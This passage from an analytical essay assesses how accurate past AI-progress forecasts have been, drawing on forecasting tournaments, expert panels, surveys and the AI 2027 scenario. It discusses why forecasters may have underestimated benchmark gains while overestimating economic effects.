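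But a milestone that no AI has reached has no obvious base rate, so good forecasting habits give less guidance about where to start. They would at least lead a forecaster who is unsure when it will happen to spread probability over many years.

Tracking the same people's forecasts on related questions at several horizons would help show whether short-range accuracy carries over. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, answered questions about both the next few years and the rest of the century, but the longest-range questions won't resolve for decades.

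An evaluator can check whether a long-range forecast is more precise than the forecaster's record justifies. Suppose someone with an excellent record on one-year questions gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving between 2038 and 2040. The record suggests that this person usually assigns probabilities carefully, but it is weak evidence that anyone in 2026 can narrow the date to a three-year window. The evaluator should therefore ask what information supports such a narrow range.

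## What do resolved AI forecasts say about the open ones?

Some forecasts of AI progress have now resolved, at horizons of a few months to about three years. Forecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially at mathematics. They overestimated some of its economic and social effects and underestimated others.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers encouraged participants to be accurate and also to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that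 each group had assigned to four things AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a university-level knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
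| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question has resolved only because an AI has won. Including it biases the sample towards events that happen early, but leaving it out raises the averages only to 12% and 30%.

Domain experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines in 2024, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

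Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there is no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

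### Why accuracy didn't settle the long-term disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. This result doesn't show whether the worried or the unworried participants are right, or that both are equally likely to be.

Nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100, so the institute could only compare the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts with their opinions about the risk. Even a strong correlation would have been evidence about the risk only if skill at forecasting two or three years ahead carries over to forecasting nearly 80 years ahead.

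Noise could also hide a real relation between skill and opinion, because 38 questions, many of them related, measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.4, and the correlation between skill and scores on these questions is 0.3. If luck is unrelated to opinions, the expected correlation between scores and worry is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is below the threshold of about 0.15 for statistical significance with 169 people.

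The biggest difficulty is that people can disagree about 2100 while making the same forecasts for the next three years. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. One group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave it 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

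Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence that favours the worried view by about 200 to 1. If one group gives an event a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%, the event happening favours the first group by only 5 to 1. It would take more than three such events, all independent, to move someone that far. The price of hydrogen won't provide that evidence. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that some of the questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, don't resolve until it is too late.

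### Questions with a fixed date

Forecasts for a fixed date are the fairest way to test whether forecasters underestimate or overestimate the pace of AI progress. For example, a forecast of the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025 resolves on the same day whether the actual score is higher or lower than predicted.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the results should fall below the forecasts' 10% quantiles, half below their medians, and so on. The 69 results were consistent with this.

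Prieto got a different result after separating the questions by type. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

Prieto doubts that all of these quantities tell us much about AI. For example, one computing question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The forecasts were also fairly poor. About 70% of them did better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, but the forecasts' average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type (higher is better). Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

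A later survey covers 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes how 421 people answered questions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graded the answers:

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
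| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each result had an independent 50% chance of being above the median, four or more would be above it 19% of the time, so this is little evidence of bias. While the survey was open, OpenAI also announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had an easier task.

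The error on revenue was much larger. Part of it came from the survey's starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, which was at the high end of the growth rates respondents wrote about, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which would happen 12% of the time if the probabilities were right and the events independent.

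AI Digest recruited this unusual group of forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That half scored about the same as the half who expected this to happen later. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Erdil as an example of how people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what the benchmarks mean for the arrival of such machines.

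Experts and superforecasters on another panel were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compares several of its forecasts with what happened.

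| | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

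The METR time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Here it means the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time.

Most of these forecasts were for dates that hadn't arrived when Todd checked them in October 2026, so the comparison is a little one-sided. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low before then, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd thinks one of their own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, might be too high. The FrontierMath result is still striking because AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

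Even forecasters with very good records have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Cotra later decided that another prediction, that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had also failed, though *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes this case as more ambiguous than it had first seemed.

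### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. We can't grade it with a proper scoring rule, because it describes one path instead of giving probabilities. That path was meant to be the most likely one, but its authors' median dates were later than the scenario's.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) instead estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means it was on schedule, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so it moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

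Other quantities were closer to the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which curve is used for METR's time horizon. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 65% in February, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They estimated the pace for METR's time horizon as either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which of two curves they used. They gave both estimates because the graph they had originally published contained an error.

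The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until about the end of 2028. Both dates assume a constant pace, which could change, so neither is a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting the 65% figure for this slowdown moved their date to mid-2030.

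Actual progress was 75% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the scenario was still closer than most forecasts. Todd counts it among the most accurate.

### A Millennium Problem 28 years early

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

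*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

To see how badly the researchers' forecast did, we need the probability it gave to the first two years. If the yearly chance is constant and the median wait is 30 years, then

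P(within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives a 4.5% probability of the event happening within two years, and so a log penalty of 3.1. A rival forecast with a median of five years would have given 24%, so the outcome shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of 5.4.

The 4.5% depends on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents to earlier surveys in this series gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Here are three hypothetical forecasts with the same 30-year median:

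| Assumption | Chance within two years |
|---|---|
| Everyone expects a constant yearly chance with a 30-year median | 4.5% |
| Half expect a 10-year median, and half a median of about 156 years | 6.9% |
| AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, each with the same constant yearly chance | 0.6% |

Later forecasters were surprised too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, those figures imply about 10% and 2% for 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance by the end of that year.

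That 5% chance covered only about half a year, so it implies a median wait of roughly seven years, much shorter than the AI researchers' 30. But the solution came within months.

However, people are discussing this milestone because it came early. If researchers had correctly forecast 30 unrelated milestones, all with a median of 30 years and a constant yearly chance, there would be a 75% chance that at least one arrived within two years. (Similarly, Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. So many people make public predictions that one success is weak evidence of skill.)

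A different selection of predictions can give the opposite impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what AI Forecast Ledger considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The other four were too fast, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because these predictions were selected for being loud, they are no more representative than one milestone picked because it came early.

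Fixed-date forecasts are therefore better evidence of a general bias, but they support a weaker conclusion than the mathematics case does, because some were too slow, some were about right and a few were too fast.

### Are forecasters habitually slow about AI?

One explanation for the misses is that forecasters persistently underestimate AI. Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year, and calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" in which techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Some experts don't agree that there is a problem.

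Sempere suggests that such a tendency could develop when people who forecast short-range events learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. That lesson is useful for questions about the next few months but may be wrong for a technology that is changing quickly.

A forecaster who treats unlikely events as impossible can have a better track record than a well-calibrated one for a long time. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a pandemic. In that case, the forecaster who said 0% will have the better record, and anyone who chose between the two by their records would pick the wrong one.

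The tendency isn't universal, though. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, Sempere's own group of successful forecasters, expected more change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. Respondents to the 2025 survey were roughly right about benchmarks. Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament showed no overall bias, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

If forecasters habitually expect AI progress later than it happens, we should move their open forecasts earlier. The tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, and if they have this bias, both numbers are probably too low. Sempere describes an incentive that could push such numbers down further. If AI does bring unimaginable wealth, a reward for having predicted it would be worth little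 to forecasters, who would already be rich.

It's hard to say how large the correction should be. AI passed the FrontierMath score that LEAP experts forecast for 2030 in about a year instead of five, while the predicted times until events in *AI 2027* need to be about a third longer. Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd says their own forecasts improved after they noticed their mistakes in late 2025, so moving the newer ones earlier would correct the same error twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are now updating too quickly.

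### One mistake, counted many times

Another possibility is that forecasters made one large mistake that affected many questions. A good candidate is that they underestimated growth in spending on AI training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament participants' forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the inputs to AI were growing. The superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by about 6–11% a year and the experts by about 6–20%, but Epoch's range was 34–91%.

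Over three years, growth of 10% a year multiplies spending by 1.3, and growth of 60% multiplies it by 4.1. The superforecasters also expected slower improvement in algorithms than Epoch did. Someone who underestimates both spending growth and algorithmic improvement will underestimate AI's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading all at once.

How much we can learn from the tournament depends greatly on whether its four AI outcomes are independent. If we treat them as independent, they shift the odds from the superforecasters to the domain experts by a factor of about 65. If all four depend entirely on one fact about the speed of progress, the factor is closer to three.

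Todd describes a similar mistake in forecasting 2025. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

A reasonable forecaster could easily make errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks two trends are equally likely to continue, and that one would lead to a score of 30% on each of ten benchmarks and the other to 70%. If the forecaster predicts 50% for all ten, every forecast will be wrong by 20 points in the same direction, whichever trend continues.

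Forecasters may also fail to consider the correct hypothesis. Sempere argues that this happens often in AI, and gives the rise of large language models as an example.

A single mistake can't easily explain all of these misses. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel, and by 2025 they had plenty of evidence that spending was growing quickly. They must have repeated the same mistake or made new ones in the same direction. This is only weak evidence of a habit of underestimating, because the misses are few and related.

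If the shared-mistake explanation is right, we should adjust each open forecast according to what it assumes about spending, computing power and the rate of progress, rather than move them all earlier by the same amount. A forecast from 2022 that assumed 10% growth in spending is out of date. A forecast from late 2026 that uses the faster trend needs no correction for the old mistake, but it could contain a new one. For example, if investors stop funding larger training runs, every forecast that assumes continued growth could turn out too early.

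### Benchmarks and the economy

The third explanation is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate how quickly this changes everything else. The Metaculus tournament showed this pattern. In the 2025 survey, the number of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was a third of what respondents expected. Epoch AI cites Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

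Evidence from the wider economy gives some support for this. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes that report's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way". Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

Revenue is the main counterexample. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated it by almost half, and the LEAP superforecasters' estimates were also too low. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

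Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it. Revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so the companies' revenue could grow much faster than expected while the economy changed as little as forecasters predicted.

It is also hard to say exactly how much work AI has automated. Sempere points out that a company could design a new restaurant around what machines do well instead of automating an existing one. The machines might then do most of the work without taking over any job in its existing form. Two forecasters who expect the same restaurants could still give different figures for automation.

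Some forecasters may know less about subjects outside AI research. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Nardo adds that these nontechnical subjects increasingly determine how AI will develop.

If benchmark gains do precede economic effects, AI's surprising results in mathematics are good evidence about milestones that consist of well-defined tasks, but weak evidence about full automation. Erdil could therefore be right about 2040 even if he underestimated progress on every benchmark.

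The same problem affects Lifland and colleagues' forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which relies on METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up. Tadepalli objects that this is evidence about automating AI research, but not about the next step, from AIs better than any human AI researcher to AIs better than experts in every field. People with long timelines usually expect that step to be slow, because AI companies may struggle to collect data in other fields.

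How much people use AI at work is therefore better evidence about Erdil's forecast than another mathematical proof. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was higher than expected at the end of 2025, and Todd expects it to reach 12% by 2027. If it does, that will be slight evidence against a long wait for full automation, although helping with a task is much easier than doing it alone.
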